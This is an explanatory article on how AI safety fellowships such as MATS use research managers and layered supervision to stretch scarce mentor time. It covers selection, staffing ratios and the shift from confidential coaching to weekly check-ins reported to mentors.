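# Research managers and layered supervision in AI safety fellowships

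## How do AI safety fellowships work, and why is mentor time scarce?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-term program that brings people into the field by having them carry out a research project under an experienced researcher. Participants arrive in cohorts, work full-time for two to three months, and usually produce a paper, a policy brief or a blog post. The program recruits these researchers as mentors, pays the participants and provides workspace.

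The largest of these programs is MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Its initials long stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. MATS supported more than 500 researchers between late 2021 and the start of 2026 (MATS, 2026). It has grown quickly since, and reported about 300 participants a year in a September job advertisement, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026). Part of the growth comes from an autumn program that MATS added to its winter and summer ones (MATS, 2026).

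A fellow is a participant in a fellowship. MATS called fellows "scholars" for years, and some of its pages still use that term. A mentor is the experienced researcher who guides the content and direction of a fellow's work. A stream is the group of fellows who work under one mentor or mentoring team, usually on a shared research agenda. The main phase is the first, full-time research period, which MATS has called the Research Phase.

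### From application to extension

Fellows tend to be early in their research careers, though not always young or new to technical work. In MATS's Winter 2023-24 cohort, according to the program's retrospective, 48% were studying for a degree and 10% already held a PhD. When asked what they would have done that winter without the program, 24% said alignment research on their own without a mentor, and 21% said a job at a technology company outside the field. Mentors, most of whom mentor alongside their main work, come from AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

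Selection at MATS now runs in three stages. Applicants first submit a general application with short written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test, and choose among seven broad tracks, from empirical machine learning to biosecurity. Those who advance choose specific streams, but applicants on the empirical track first take standardized assessments, including a three-to-five-hour coding test. Mentors then read the applications to their streams, often interview applicants or set them a trial task, and rank the applicants they want. A final match combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' rankings.

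The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks at 40 hours a week. The most recent MATS cohort ran for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, 2026. Fellows traditionally submit a written research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. For Summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing for experiments, plus free housing, food and travel. After the main phase, fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research with less mentor contact.

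Other programs have the same basic structure but differ in size. Pivotal (2026) takes about 25 fellows at a time for nine weeks in London, gives each a weekly one-to-one meeting with an outside mentor, and offers strong projects extensions of up to six months. It accepts around 3% of applicants.

### How many hours a mentor gives

Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who ran the Summer 2023 MATS cohort, estimated that mentors often have only one to two hours a week to talk with fellows about the technical side of their research. When MATS asked fellows the following winter, they reported a median of 2.0 hours a week communicating with their mentor and a mean of 3.0. The gap between the two implies that some fellows got much more time than the rest, which fits Rocket and colleagues' finding that mentors in the summer cohort fell into two clusters by time spent. The winter figures are fellows'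 own estimates, and "communicating" is broader than meeting, since it presumably includes messages and comments on drafts.

Two hours with a mentor is 5% of a fellow's 40-hour week. During the other 38 hours, the fellow is choosing what to try next, fixing code, reading, or stuck, and the mentor may not hear about it until the next meeting.

The standard offer has barely changed since. For 2026, MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. The actual time varies widely by stream. Two of the biosecurity streams in the autumn cohort offer one meeting of 30 to 60 minutes. Another mentor in that cohort plans half an hour every Monday and Thursday for strategic direction, and warns applicants that "I will not debug code." At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that tries to explain the behavior of neural networks mathematically,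 the minimum is an hour, but two or three are not uncommon. One mentor on MATS's *Summer 2026* page combined an hour alone with each fellow and a two-hour group meeting.

An hour or two of a mentor's time adds up across fellows. The Winter 2023-24 cohort had 63 fellows. The introduction to MATS's retrospective credits 20 mentors, but a later section names 23 (7 returning and 16 new), so 23 is the better count. At a mean of three hours per fellow, mentoring would take 189 hours a week, or a little over eight hours per mentor, which is a full working day. That is an upper estimate, because a group meeting takes one hour of the mentor's time but is counted in several fellows' answers. Still, most of a day each week is a lot for someone who also has a research job, and the estimate excludes the time mentors spend reading applications before the program starts.

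When MATS surveyed its mentors, 95% said that time spent on one more fellow would have slowed their own projects, and 20% said it would have reduced their time for the fellows they already had. Asked how they would have spent the winter without the program, 74% of respondents said they would have spent more time on the projects they were already pursuing outside MATS, and 26% said they would have spent some of the time on projects they had no room for while mentoring. A few would have mentored elsewhere. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, was running its Astra Fellowship that same winter, so fellowships compete for mentors' time with each other as well as with research.

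The percentages come from at most 23 people, so 95% means everyone except one. They also show only whether mentoring would take time from other projects, not whether it would take an hour a week or a day. There is little doubt that it takes some time, though, and this is awkward for a fellowship because the projects that mentors put aside are themselves AI safety research. MATS cited the 74% figure as a reason to keep its admission bar high, because mentoring a weak fellow uses hours that a strong researcher would otherwise have spent on research.

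### Three limits on size

The number of fellows a program can take may be limited by mentor hours, money, or the number of applicants its mentors want. It is hard for an outsider to tell from numbers like these which limit applies, since each leaves a mentor with fewer fellows than they might have had. MATS has often said that its limit is mentor time, and Rocket and colleagues described the program as "principally bottlenecked on mentor time".

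MATS was short of money in both of these cohorts. Mentors stated the maximum number of fellows they would accept, and MATS executives allocated the places they could afford according to where they thought one more fellow would do the most good. An experienced mentor might get a fourth fellow before a new mentor got a first, but the new mentor might get one before the experienced mentor got an eighth. In Winter 2023-24, most mentors received fewer places than they had requested, and places went unfilled more often for lack of stipend money than for lack of mentors. MATS therefore concluded that most of its mentors could probably have taken more fellows without spending less time with each.

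The size of the stipend shows how tightly money was binding. After surveying its alumni, MATS and the organization that paid the grants cut the rate from $40 an hour to $30, and MATS estimated that the saving let it admit about 18 more people. That is over a quarter of the cohort, added without any increase in the budget. (The survey had found that 35% of alumni would have come for nothing, though it could not reach anyone whom low pay had kept away.)

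All of this is consistent with the 95% figure. Mentors wanted more fellows than they got, although for nearly all of them, taking on another would have meant doing less research. Their time was valuable, but it was not the first resource to run out.

Funding has since become easier to get, but it still matters. When Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, was raising funds for the 2026 programs, he called the organization well-funded but put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. At that price, going from 100 fellows to 120 adds about $816,000 to the cost of a single cohort. An additional fellow probably costs more now, since the monthly stipend alone has risen from $5,000 in Autumn 2026 to $6,400 in the Winter 2027 program that MATS (2026) has announced. In its September advertisement, MATS listed funding, office space, housing and research management capacity as the constraints that can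 force it to reallocate fellows among mentors. Research managers, whom programs hire to make mentors' time go further, can therefore be in short supply too.

Mentors differ on how scarce suitable applicants are. In Summer 2023, 461 people applied, but one mentor took nobody because no application met that mentor's standard. The following winter, mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, and MATS described the applicants who just missed out as generally quite talented.

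The fullest data are for Summer 2026 and come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data hosted outside the organization's own website. Of 2,203 applicants, 804 reached the mentors. At least one stream ranked 189 of those, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. The waiting list is evidence that mentors wanted more applicants than there were places for, although a mentor who ranked a reserve candidate had not necessarily agreed to supervise them. Mentors did not rank roughly three-quarters of the applicants they saw.

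Mentor time also limits the selection process. In Winter 2023-24, MATS paid for an outside coding test to spare mentors some of the screening, but the budget covered only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, and mentors had to review every application by hand to decide who should take it. By Summer 2026, MATS had centralized the review. Automated scoring removed 1,187 people before any mentor read their applications, and MATS's stated purpose was to shrink the pool to a size the streams could review. Some of those people may have been good, but finding out would have taken more mentor time.

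MATS's growth gives some indication of which limit matters now. MATS announced the Summer 2026 fellow and mentor counts below in advance.

| Cohort | Applicants | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 429 | 63 | 23 | 2.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

Between the first cohort and the last, the number of fellows doubled while the number of mentors rose more than sixfold. MATS expanded by finding more mentors rather than asking each one to take on more fellows. The last cohort's ratio of fellows to mentors makes the program look somewhat better than it is, because many mentors now work in teams. In the stream led by Anthropic researchers, a project has one primary mentor and sometimes several co-mentors, all of whom count toward the total of 100. A fellow can still expect a minimum of only one hour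 a week with a mentor.

Fellowships cannot keep recruiting mentors indefinitely, because the same people are in demand across the field. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that a major bottleneck for technical organizations was the scarcity of senior people able to supervise others. He wrote that even with funding, each senior person can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality degrades. Teichman was summarizing impressions, mainly about hiring, and he did not put a number on that limit. But fellowships draw their mentors from the same small group of senior researchers, and every organization that hires a fellow needs one of them to manage that fellow.

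Programs have responded with layered supervision, which divides the supervision of one fellow among several people or groups. The most visible layer is the research manager, a program employee who meets fellows regularly to discuss progress and obstacles and often updates their mentors. Some programs have a scoping phase, in which fellows choose and plan a project before doing most of the research, and someone reviews the written plan. Peers are another layer, since fellows who share an office or a stream work together and comment on each other's ideas. Selected fellows continue to receive supervision during the extension, after the main phase, though by then they are expected to need less of it.

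## What does a research manager do, and what stays with the mentor?

A research manager (RM) helps fellows plan their work, stick to the plan and deal with obstacles, while the mentor remains responsible for the content of the research. Cameron Holmes's *About my Job* gives the fullest description of the RM's many varied tasks. Holmes became an RM at MATS in London at the start of 2025, after ten years as a technical product manager in finance. The account mostly covers the extension, when fellows work more independently, so it may fit the main phase in Berkeley less well.

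### The research manager's week

Each week, Holmes met each fellow alone for about 30 minutes and spent an average of roughly 60 more minutes per fellow on follow-up. The follow-up time varied widely from week to week, because a fellow with a paper to submit may need hours of reading while another fellow needs no follow-up.

In a MATS post about the job, the senior RM Daniel Filan assumed about six fellows per RM. At 90 minutes each, six fellows take up nine hours of a 40-hour week. RMs spend some of the remaining time with mentors and some helping to run the program. For example, Filan has worked on choosing MATS's mentors, and Holmes organized talks and lab visits, drafted internal policies, set up a catering system and looked for new office space.

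The weekly meeting covers the fellow's progress and wellbeing. Avery Griffin, who was a MATS fellow before becoming an RM there, wrote in the same post that an RM has to find out in a 30-minute conversation how someone is doing, including what they are thinking about but not mentioning. Ordinary questions about the research can bring this out. In Winter 2023-24, one fellow told MATS that their RM constantly asked what exactly was slowing them down. While answering, the fellow realized that they were almost always short of sleep.

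The fellow and the RM also agree on goals for the coming week, and the RM later asks whether the fellow met them. Fellows need this partly because they underestimate how long research takes. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, that used RMs for its 2023 cohort, found weekly goals crucial for some participants. Its examples of bad plans were expecting to write a section in a day and expecting to use code that somebody else had already written. (In the second case, there was no such code.)

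RMs also help fellows prepare for their weekly meeting with the mentor. A fellow who attended MATS from January to March 2026 described these meetings in *The serious people are in War Mode*. Every Thursday, the fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present the week's experiments, discuss the results and plan the next ones. Sometimes they learned in the meeting that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. With so little time, it matters what the fellow brings up. Before mentor meetings, Holmes went through fellows' uncertainties with them and helped them work out what they needed from the mentor.

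Holmes also tried to challenge fellows' plans, conclusions and theory of change (how they expected the project to reduce the risk). This did not come naturally, but in Holmes's experience, an RM who offers a lot of support and little criticism early in a project can steer a fellow toward uninformative experiments. Useful criticism does not always require technical knowledge. Holmes could sometimes contribute a surprising amount by discussing "The Project With Alice" in the abstract and asking about priorities, collaboration and what the fellow was unsure of.

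Much of the follow-up is reading and commenting on fellows' project plans, blog posts and papers, and on their applications for grants, jobs and PhDs. RMs also help fellows weigh career options and practice for interviews, and they deal with computing accounts, expense claims and the program's deadlines. One RM in Winter 2023-24 set up a fellow's cloud computing, and another resolved serious problems within a group. MATS also has separate community managers for mental health problems and conflicts with a mentor.

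Few fellows need all of this. Jeffrey Heninger, another MATS RM, wrote that some fellows benefit most from someone who gets into the details of their research topic, some from help with scheduling, and some from having someone to talk to about the emotions an intensive program brings up. For some of Holmes's fellows, the relationship was little more than a weekly progress check. Such a broad role can also leave fellows unsure what to ask for. After its Spring 2024 extension, MATS considered explaining more clearly what RMs offer and how fellows can best use them.

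### What the mentor gets

Holmes thinks the RM's core responsibility is to the fellow, but RMs also help mentors. The RM can send the mentor a short progress report that summarizes the notes from meetings with the fellow, leaving out anything sensitive. RMs plan for the stream's milestones, such as the research plan and the final presentation, and sometimes run project management sessions. They also help fellows prepare demonstrations and explain their results, so the mentor doesn't have to work out what a fellow has found.

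One mentor in the Winter 2023-24 cohort, who was short of time, told MATS that the RM had helped a fellow write the program's reports. The RM knew what structure MATS expected, so the mentor could concentrate on the content. The RM's weekly meetings also revealed small problems and dissatisfactions that the mentor would have noticed late or not at all. Another mentor in the cohort reported replacing group meetings with individual ones after the RM passed on feedback from the fellows.

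Some mentors were less positive. One said the RM could not answer a fellow's questions about applying for the extension, so the mentor had to contact the people in charge directly. Another wished the RM had asked more actively for feedback on the fellows. An RM's job includes passing feedback from the mentor to the fellow as well as news from the fellow to the mentor, since the fellow may not know what the mentor thinks of their work.

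Every mentor who answered MATS's question about this said they could have done some of the work themselves, but 57% said they would probably not have spent the time. One mentor who had no RM guessed that RMs would be better at fixing productivity problems and discussing personal conflicts. So the division of work reflects how busy mentors are at least as much as what they can do.

### Who is responsible for what

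In *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, a MATS RM with six months' experience divides the work simply. The mentor and the fellow discuss what research the fellow has done and what to do next, by default for 30 minutes a week (less than the minimum MATS advertises). The RM works with the fellow on "literally everything else". This RM prefers the title "research coach".

Other accounts from MATS show more overlap. The table combines them, and individual streams will depart from it.

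| Task | Who leads | How the work divides |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise | Mentor | The RM can point the fellow to papers and other experts |
| Judging results and choosing the next experiments | Mentor | The RM talks them through with the fellow beforehand |
| Endorsing the fellow for an extension or a job | Mentor | The RM helps with the application |
| Weekly goals and accountability | RM | The mentor influences which research tasks come first |
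| Preparing for mentor meetings | RM | The fellow and the RM decide what to raise |
| Wellbeing and productivity | RM | The mentor may adjust deadlines or meetings |
| Career planning | RM | The mentor may add advice and contacts |
| Computing, expenses and program deadlines | RM | The mentor is rarely involved |
| Comments on drafts | Shared | The mentor concentrates on content, the RM on structure and clarity |
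| Challenging the plan | Shared | The mentor tests the science, the RM the purpose, steps and dates |
| Advice on research direction | Shared, but disputed | The mentor and the fellow decide, and the RM's say varies |

Programs differ most on the last row. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) tells applicants in its job advertisement, *Research Manager, AI Safety*, that they will not set research directions or objectives, because those belong to mentors and fellows. GovAI, a think tank that runs AI policy fellowships in London and Washington, divides the work similarly in its *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. Its RMs make sure that fellows set clear goals and timelines, while the mentor, whom GovAI calls a supervisor, has the main responsibility for feedback on the work.

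MATS gives its RMs more say in the research. In MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), the job includes advising on research directions, and an RM may join the research team in a supporting role. Holmes lists similar work as "pseudo-mentorship", which covers whether a direction is tractable, whether it still serves the goals of AI safety, and which experiments to run. Holmes adds that RMs do this only occasionally, with more scope in the extension. A part-time London post, *Research Manager, AI Governance*, goes further. Its first listed duty is "research mentorship", with feedback on methods and project direction for 8 to 14 fellows, and it is open to people early in their own careers.

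None of these programs wants the RM to overrule the mentor, but even CBAI expects its RMs to help with methods and data analysis. How hard an RM should argue for a different direction is an open question. An RM who discusses the project every week may realize that it is failing before the mentor does. But the RM usually knows less about the subject, and a fellow who gets conflicting advice from the two could lose days deciding whom to believe.

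An RM may also take on more of the mentor's role when the mentor is hard to reach. One fellow in Winter 2023-24, whose mentor knew the project only at a high level, reported getting enough mentorship from another fellow and the RM. An RM can also contribute enough to become an author. Filan co-authored one fellow's paper, and CBAI allows co-authorship if the mentor and the fellow approve.

### An invented example: a stalled project

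The fellow in this example is invented, but the meetings and the division of work follow the accounts above.

Marta is in the fifth week of the main phase. She is training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to detect when the model is lying. On questions outside its training data, the probe is right about half the time, no better than chance. She has tried 14 training settings in two weeks, and each Thursday she has told her mentor that she is still tuning.

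On Tuesday she meets her RM for half an hour. The RM asks what she expected to learn from each of the 14 runs, and for most of them she has no answer. They write down two possible explanations. Many examples in her dataset might be mislabeled, or the model might be too small to represent the difference between lying and making a mistake. The RM does not know which is more likely and asks which is easier to check. Marta thinks she could read 100 examples in an afternoon, so that becomes her goal for Wednesday.

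Marta also mentions that she has been working past midnight. She has been playing down the problem on Thursdays because she wants her mentor to endorse her for the extension. With her permission, the RM writes to the mentor that the project has been stuck for two weeks and that Marta would like to use the next meeting to decide whether to continue it. The RM then introduces Marta to a fellow in another stream who has built a similar dataset.

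On Wednesday Marta finds that 30 of the 100 labels are wrong. She writes up the result in half a page and asks whether the probe is worth saving.

Her mentor reads the half page just before their 40-minute meeting on Thursday. The mentor says the bad labels explain part of the failure, but the model may be too small even with good ones. The mentor suggests that Marta correct the labels and try a larger model. If the probe is still below 60% in a week, she should drop it and study why the small model fails, which would be a more modest but publishable project.

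On Friday the RM helps Marta break the week into tasks and request more computing power, since the larger model costs more to run. They move a deadline in her research plan and agree that she will stop work at ten each night. On Monday the RM messages her to ask whether the labels are done. Since Tuesday, the RM has spent about an hour and a half on Marta, roughly twice as long as the mentor.

The RM never knew what was wrong with the probe. An RM who had trained probes might have asked to see the data in the first week and saved Marta several days. That RM might also have been confident in a wrong theory and had her test it before the mentor heard about the problem.

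### How much research experience does the job need?

Holmes, who came to the job from product management, found that it did not always require a deep technical understanding of a fellow's work. When a reader asked how to tell whether they would make a good RM, Holmes suggested checking whether they had a broad understanding of the research field. An RM should know where a project fits in the field, even if they couldn't do the project themselves.

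MATS's own post about the role, to which Filan, Heninger and Griffin contributed, is stricter. It says that being friendly and supportive is not enough, and that an RM needs relevant knowledge and research experience to give helpful feedback. Many of the RMs MATS has presented publicly have a research background. Filan has studied for a PhD in AI at Berkeley, and Heninger worked on nuclear fusion. Jonathan Michala and Lovkush Agarwal both have doctorates in mathematics, according to their MATS staff profiles. Agarwal, who was also a lecturer and a data scientist, gives fellows technical guidance in several research areas.

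In Winter 2023-24, MATS asked mentors which skills RMs could develop, and 40% of those with an RM suggested more research experience. This was probably about six people, since totals and averages elsewhere in the survey imply about 15 respondents. The question prompted mentors to suggest an improvement. Nearly all of them were satisfied with the time their RM had spent on their stream, and all who answered wanted to keep working with an RM, though one preferred a different one. The 40% shouldn't be read as a judgment that the RMs were unqualified, but about six out of 15 is a lot of mentors to agree on one improvement. MATS announced that prior research experience would be a key factor in hiring three or four more RMs for Summer 2024.

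It did not become a strict requirement. In a later advertisement, apparently for winter 2024-25, MATS sought "resourceful generalists" with project management, critical thinking and interpersonal skills. In the current one, MATS asks for two to five years' experience across a mix of fields, and counts mentoring and managing people as well as technical research.

Other programs look for different expertise. GovAI's Washington office looks for knowledge of American policy, according to *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*. ERA's *AI Research Managers*, written for its 2026 winter fellowship, calls for a strong background in AI safety and governance. Principles of Intelligence's *Research Manager* is for a fellowship in Cape Town that brings people from other disciplines into AI safety. Its research managers must be fluent enough in machine learning to support technical projects,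 including some in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

| Program | What it asks for | What it would also like |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 2 to 5 years across management, research, policy or mentoring | A PhD or similar research experience |
| CBAI | Substantial analytical work of one's own | Published AI safety research |
| GovAI, London | Project management and coaching skills | Research experience |
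| GovAI, Washington | Broad familiarity with US policy, especially on AI | Contacts in Washington technology policy |
| ERA | Deep understanding of the field, and experience evaluating research proposals | Considered views on which research to prioritize |
| Principles of Intelligence | Experience supporting researchers, and fluency in machine learning | Strong understanding of interpretability |

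Some of these differences follow from the fellows' projects. A policy fellowship has little need for an RM who can train neural networks. But GovAI's London office treats research experience as optional even though its RMs give feedback on fellows' research plans and outputs. It must believe that people who haven't been researchers can give good enough feedback, or can learn to.

Job requirements also depend on who is available. In January 2026, after talking to Ryan Kidd of MATS, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours reported that research management was a substantial bottleneck. According to its article *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves rather than manage other people's, and an excellent RM often need not be a great researcher and can come from project management, people management or executive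 coaching. A program that insisted on strong researchers would be competing for them with every research organization in the field. MATS may accept coaches and project managers because they do the job just as well, or because it cannot find enough researchers who want it.

One way to find more RMs is to recruit researchers temporarily. In *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, a researcher who managed six groups on the MARS program argues that other researchers should try the job for about three months. They would see how five or so groups work in the time it takes to finish one project of their own, and learn to lead a group later. The argument is deliberately one-sided, though the researcher admits that RMs do not advance their own research, may lose momentum on existing projects, and can find managing others emotionally taxing. The advice is also aimed at people who already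 have a first-author publication, which further narrows the pool.

Fellows disagree about how much an RM's subject knowledge matters. In ERA's survey of its 2023 cohort, some said this knowledge had profoundly shaped their project, while others had little need for it. The difference seemed to depend on the mentor and the type of project. Most fellows got considerably more out of discussing the substance of their research with their mentors than with their RMs, though most found the discussions with RMs somewhat useful too. Some complained that the RMs were too junior. ERA now expects much more expertise from RMs, perhaps in response to that complaint, or perhaps only because it has since had better applicants to choose from.

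MATS has a way of describing these differences among its own staff. RMs there have rated themselves by dividing 15 points among four skills, as players do for characters in a role-playing game. Holmes's division was:

| Skill | Points |
|---|---|
| People management | 6 |
| Research supervision | 4 |
| Project management | 3 |
| Life coaching | 2 |

Everyone has the same 15 points to divide, so the points show the balance of a person's strengths, not how good they are. Holmes put more than a quarter of them into research supervision, which is a fair amount for someone who thinks deep technical knowledge is often unnecessary. But much of Holmes's work was in the extension, where RMs have more room to advise on research. Other RMs divided their points very differently. MATS's current advertisement uses another set of four strengths: theory, engineering, management and communication. An RM hired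 for theory gives feedback on research direction. One hired for engineering helps fellows get better at building experiments, which could help those whose mentor refuses to debug code.

MATS does not expect every RM to have the same skills, and how much research experience a fellow's RM needs depends on the fellow's mentor and own experience. An RM's research experience matters least to a fellow who has an attentive mentor but keeps missing deadlines. It matters far more to a fellow who has never run an experiment and sees a mentor for half an hour a week. Holmes thinks part of the skill is noticing quickly where an RM's strengths match what the fellow needs. This only works up to a point, because an RM cannot acquire a research background during one main phase. One mentor in Winter 2023-24 had the impression that RMs had quite different working styles, and wanted to try another RM to see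 which suited them best.

### Senior research managers

MATS has added another layer above the RMs. When it advertised for RMs in April 2025, they reported mainly to its Research Director (MATS, 2025). By March 2026 it wanted senior RMs who would start by leading three or four others (MATS, *Senior Research Manager*, 2026). Each team supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows. If four RMs share them equally, each has 5 to 16 fellows and, at Holmes's 90 minutes per fellow, would spend 7.5 to 24 hours a week on them. An RM with 16 fellows would have much less time for mentors, events and internal projects than Filan does with six.

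A senior RM meets one-on-one with each RM every week to review fellows' progress and give feedback. In another weekly meeting, the senior RM tells the Research Director or the London Director which fellows and projects are at risk. Senior RMs also track feedback from fellows and mentors and whether fellows complete their milestones. They pass conflicts between researchers to the head of the community team. If Marta's mentor had ignored the RM's message, the RM could have taken the problem to a senior RM. Holmes handled questions of this kind about both fellows and mentors.

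Holmes also ran weekly sessions in which the London RMs discussed difficult or interesting cases without naming the fellows. An RM with six fellows may see a particular problem, such as two teammates who have stopped speaking, only once in a cohort. The sessions let each RM learn from cases the others had handled. Even without names, though, colleagues in a small office may be able to guess who a fellow is.

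For these posts, MATS requires at least three years of management experience and two in a technical industry, while research experience is only desirable. The requirements therefore shift further toward managing people as the job becomes more senior. A senior RM may still look after fellows directly, but has less time for them. After being promoted, Holmes managed half as many fellows and spent less than half the week on research management.

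## Why did required check-ins replace optional, confidential coaching?

Research managers pass information between fellows, mentors and the people who run the program. Before MATS had research managers, it offered a service called Scholar Support that worked in nearly the opposite way. Under this service, introduced in the Winter 2022-23 cohort, a fellow who wanted help booked a meeting with a coach, and the coach kept the conversation from the fellow's mentor. About a year later, MATS largely replaced the service with weekly check-ins and written summaries for mentors. Fellows lost some privacy as a result, although MATS had recently said it was essential that they could seek help without their evaluators seeing.

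### Coaching by appointment

In Summer 2023, Scholar Support had five coaches. They helped fellows choose between research directions, finish projects, get more done in a day, plan careers and communicate better with mentors and collaborators. Rocket and colleagues justified the service partly by the shortage of mentor time and partly by the idea that a specialist might give better career and productivity advice than an AI researcher. They were also concerned that fellows had a motive to hide problems from mentors, who evaluate them, so the coaches kept their work separate from mentors and all other evaluators.

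Coaches did not normally meet mentors, but they did meet MATS's leadership, and MATS's executives made the final decision about who could stay for the extension. MATS therefore had to keep coaching separate from evaluation inside the organization as well.

Over the eight weeks of the main phase, 49 of the 60 fellows booked at least one meeting, and 35 booked more than one. The 197 meetings totaled 160 hours. Ten fellows took half of that time, an average of eight hours each, or an hour a week. The other 39 who booked averaged about two hours in total, and 11 fellows had no meetings.

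Such uneven use could mean that the service was working well, since some people need far more help than others. It could also mean that some fellows who needed help didn't seek it, because a fellow has to notice a problem and believe a coach could help before booking a meeting. The fellow who realized they were short of sleep only while answering a research manager's questions would probably not have booked a meeting about it. A shortage of appointments is unlikely to have kept people away. The 160 hours of meetings average four hours per week for each of the five coaches over eight weeks, though the coaches also ran workshops and office hours.

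Twenty-eight fellows wrote about what had helped them. Career advice came up most often (28%), followed by deciding which tasks to do first (25%), while 10% mentioned being held accountable. Much of this help concerned the fellow more than the project. MATS later said that Scholar Support concentrated on matters only indirectly related to research, such as time management, and that its staff had noticed gaps in what the coaches could offer.

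### The pilot with Ethan Perez

MATS tried an alternative in the extension that began in September 2023. Its program coordinator in London worked with Ethan Perez, a mentor who does research at Anthropic. Each of Perez's fellows had to attend a weekly check-in, where the coordinator asked four things:

- how the project was going
- what was holding it up most
- whether the fellow's use of computing, or need for it, had changed
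- whether the fellow had any feedback for Perez that week

The coordinator condensed the answers into a weekly report for Perez. Perez told MATS that the notes were adding "almost all of the value" of his one-to-one check-ins with fellows, and that they included things he would have liked to know earlier. MATS reported that the pilot had exceeded its expectations and made research management its main form of one-to-one support the following winter.

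| | Scholar Support, Summer 2023 | Perez pilot, Autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a meeting | The fellow, by booking | MATS, every week |
| Main subject | Productivity, careers, planning and communication | Progress on the research and obstacles to it |
| Who meets one mentor's fellows | Possibly several coaches | One research manager |
| What the mentor hears | Nothing from the coach | A weekly report |

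The pilot was weak evidence for changing a whole program. It involved only one mentor, who had helped run it, and did not compare its fellows with similar ones who stayed on Scholar Support. It also took place during the extension, after the fellows had been selected in a process where mentors' endorsements counted heavily. That selection gives fellows in the main phase their strongest reason to hide problems, so the pilot's fellows may have been franker with the coordinator than someone in the fifth week of the main phase would be.

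MATS was leaning toward the change anyway. While the extension was still under way, Rocket and colleagues wrote that strict confidentiality might be leaving "too much value on the table". They expected mentors to benefit from knowing how their fellows were doing. They also thought support staff could help fellows better if they knew the mentor's goals, especially when the mentor's research direction changed partway through.

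### Required meetings and reported meetings

MATS made meetings compulsory and began telling mentors about them as part of the same change. A program could instead require weekly coaching but keep it confidential, or report on meetings that are optional. Some of the arguments for the new model support only one of the two changes.

One MATS staff member thought research management was more valuable than Scholar Support because MATS offered it to everyone in a stream, without waiting for them to bring a problem. MATS's retrospective on Winter 2023-24 gives another reason for offering support by default, which is that fellows don't have to weigh how asking for it might affect their reputation. If everyone in an office sees a research manager on Tuesdays, nobody can infer from a meeting that something has gone wrong. Both points are arguments for regular meetings, and they would apply equally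 if the mentor heard nothing about them.

Regular meetings give some fellows appointments they don't need, and may leave less help for those who need a lot. One experienced researcher working alone told MATS that the meetings were not a great use of time, apart from help with ideas for the research plan. If each of the 60 fellows in Summer 2023 had met a coach for half an hour a week, the meetings would have taken 240 hours instead of 160, but the ten heaviest users would have had four hours each instead of eight. A research manager can still give extra time to a fellow in difficulty, as the manager in Marta's case did.

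In practice, the winter requirement was more a strong default than a strict rule. Some mentors had no research manager. Of the 56 fellows who filled in the final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once, while 82% of the summer cohort had booked a coach. The bigger difference was probably how often fellows met with a manager or coach, which these percentages do not measure.

MATS has not concluded that compulsory sessions are always better. In the same winter cohort, it enrolled fellows in weekly discussions of AI safety strategy unless they opted out. More than half wanted fewer discussions, so MATS decided to make them voluntary. Each discussion could take half a day including the reading, a much larger demand than a 30-minute check-in about a fellow's own project.

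### What a fellow might hide from a mentor

Mentors both help fellows and judge them. In 2023, MATS's executives chose fellows for the extension based mainly on mentors' endorsements, research plan grades, and whether the fellow had won outside funding. Rocket and colleagues noted that a mentor's opinion might also reach the grantmakers who provided that funding. Some mentors went on to hire their fellows. Admitting to two wasted weeks could therefore hurt a fellow's prospects, even if the mentor could have solved the problem in five minutes. That is why Marta, the invented fellow with the failing probe, kept telling her mentor that she was still tuning it.

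Mentors can also judge fellows early. Halfway through Winter 2023-24, MATS asked mentors to rate each fellow's technical skill, knowledge of the field, research judgment and theory of change. Mentors also rated how strongly they believed the fellow should receive further support from MATS or grantmakers. A fellow who got stuck in the third week had perhaps two weeks to recover before the mentor gave these ratings.

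It is hard to know how much fellows conceal. MATS found that they are sometimes reluctant to tell mentors what they need, which could mean a few people or most of a cohort. Even though research managers reported to mentors, one winter fellow told MATS that the main benefit of having one was being able to talk safely about dilemmas and confusions. Fellows were also as willing to recommend research management as Scholar Support, with an average score of 7.9 out of 10 for each. Neither is strong evidence about candor, because a fellow who told the research manager nothing important, for fear of the mentor hearing it, could still have found the meetings pleasant and useful.

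Confidentiality is also a drawback when a coach learns that a project is failing, because the coach can advise the fellow but cannot alert the mentor, who is usually the person best placed to change the project. The coach has to rely on the fellow to raise the problem. Scholar Support did coach fellows on communicating with their mentors, and that was probably enough for some of them.

### What the mentor learns from reports

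Mentors in the winter cohort liked hearing about fellows from a second person. One told MATS that the research manager's updates were a way to check for anything the mentor ought to know that the fellow had not said directly. Scholar Support, by contrast, had promised fellows that a coach would not pass on what they had chosen not to tell their mentor. A mentor can want this information for good reasons and still use it, perhaps unintentionally, when deciding whom to endorse.

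The benefit is mostly saved time. Another mentor reported that the updates helped to gauge how a fellow felt about the project's direction. This mentor thought that mentor and fellow would probably have settled on the same direction without the research manager, but would have taken longer. In a ten-week program, hearing about a problem nine days sooner saves more than a tenth of the time available.

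Reports are particularly useful to a mentor in another city, who sees the fellow only on a screen and can't see that the fellow has stopped coming to the office. The research manager is usually in the building and can summarize what is going on.

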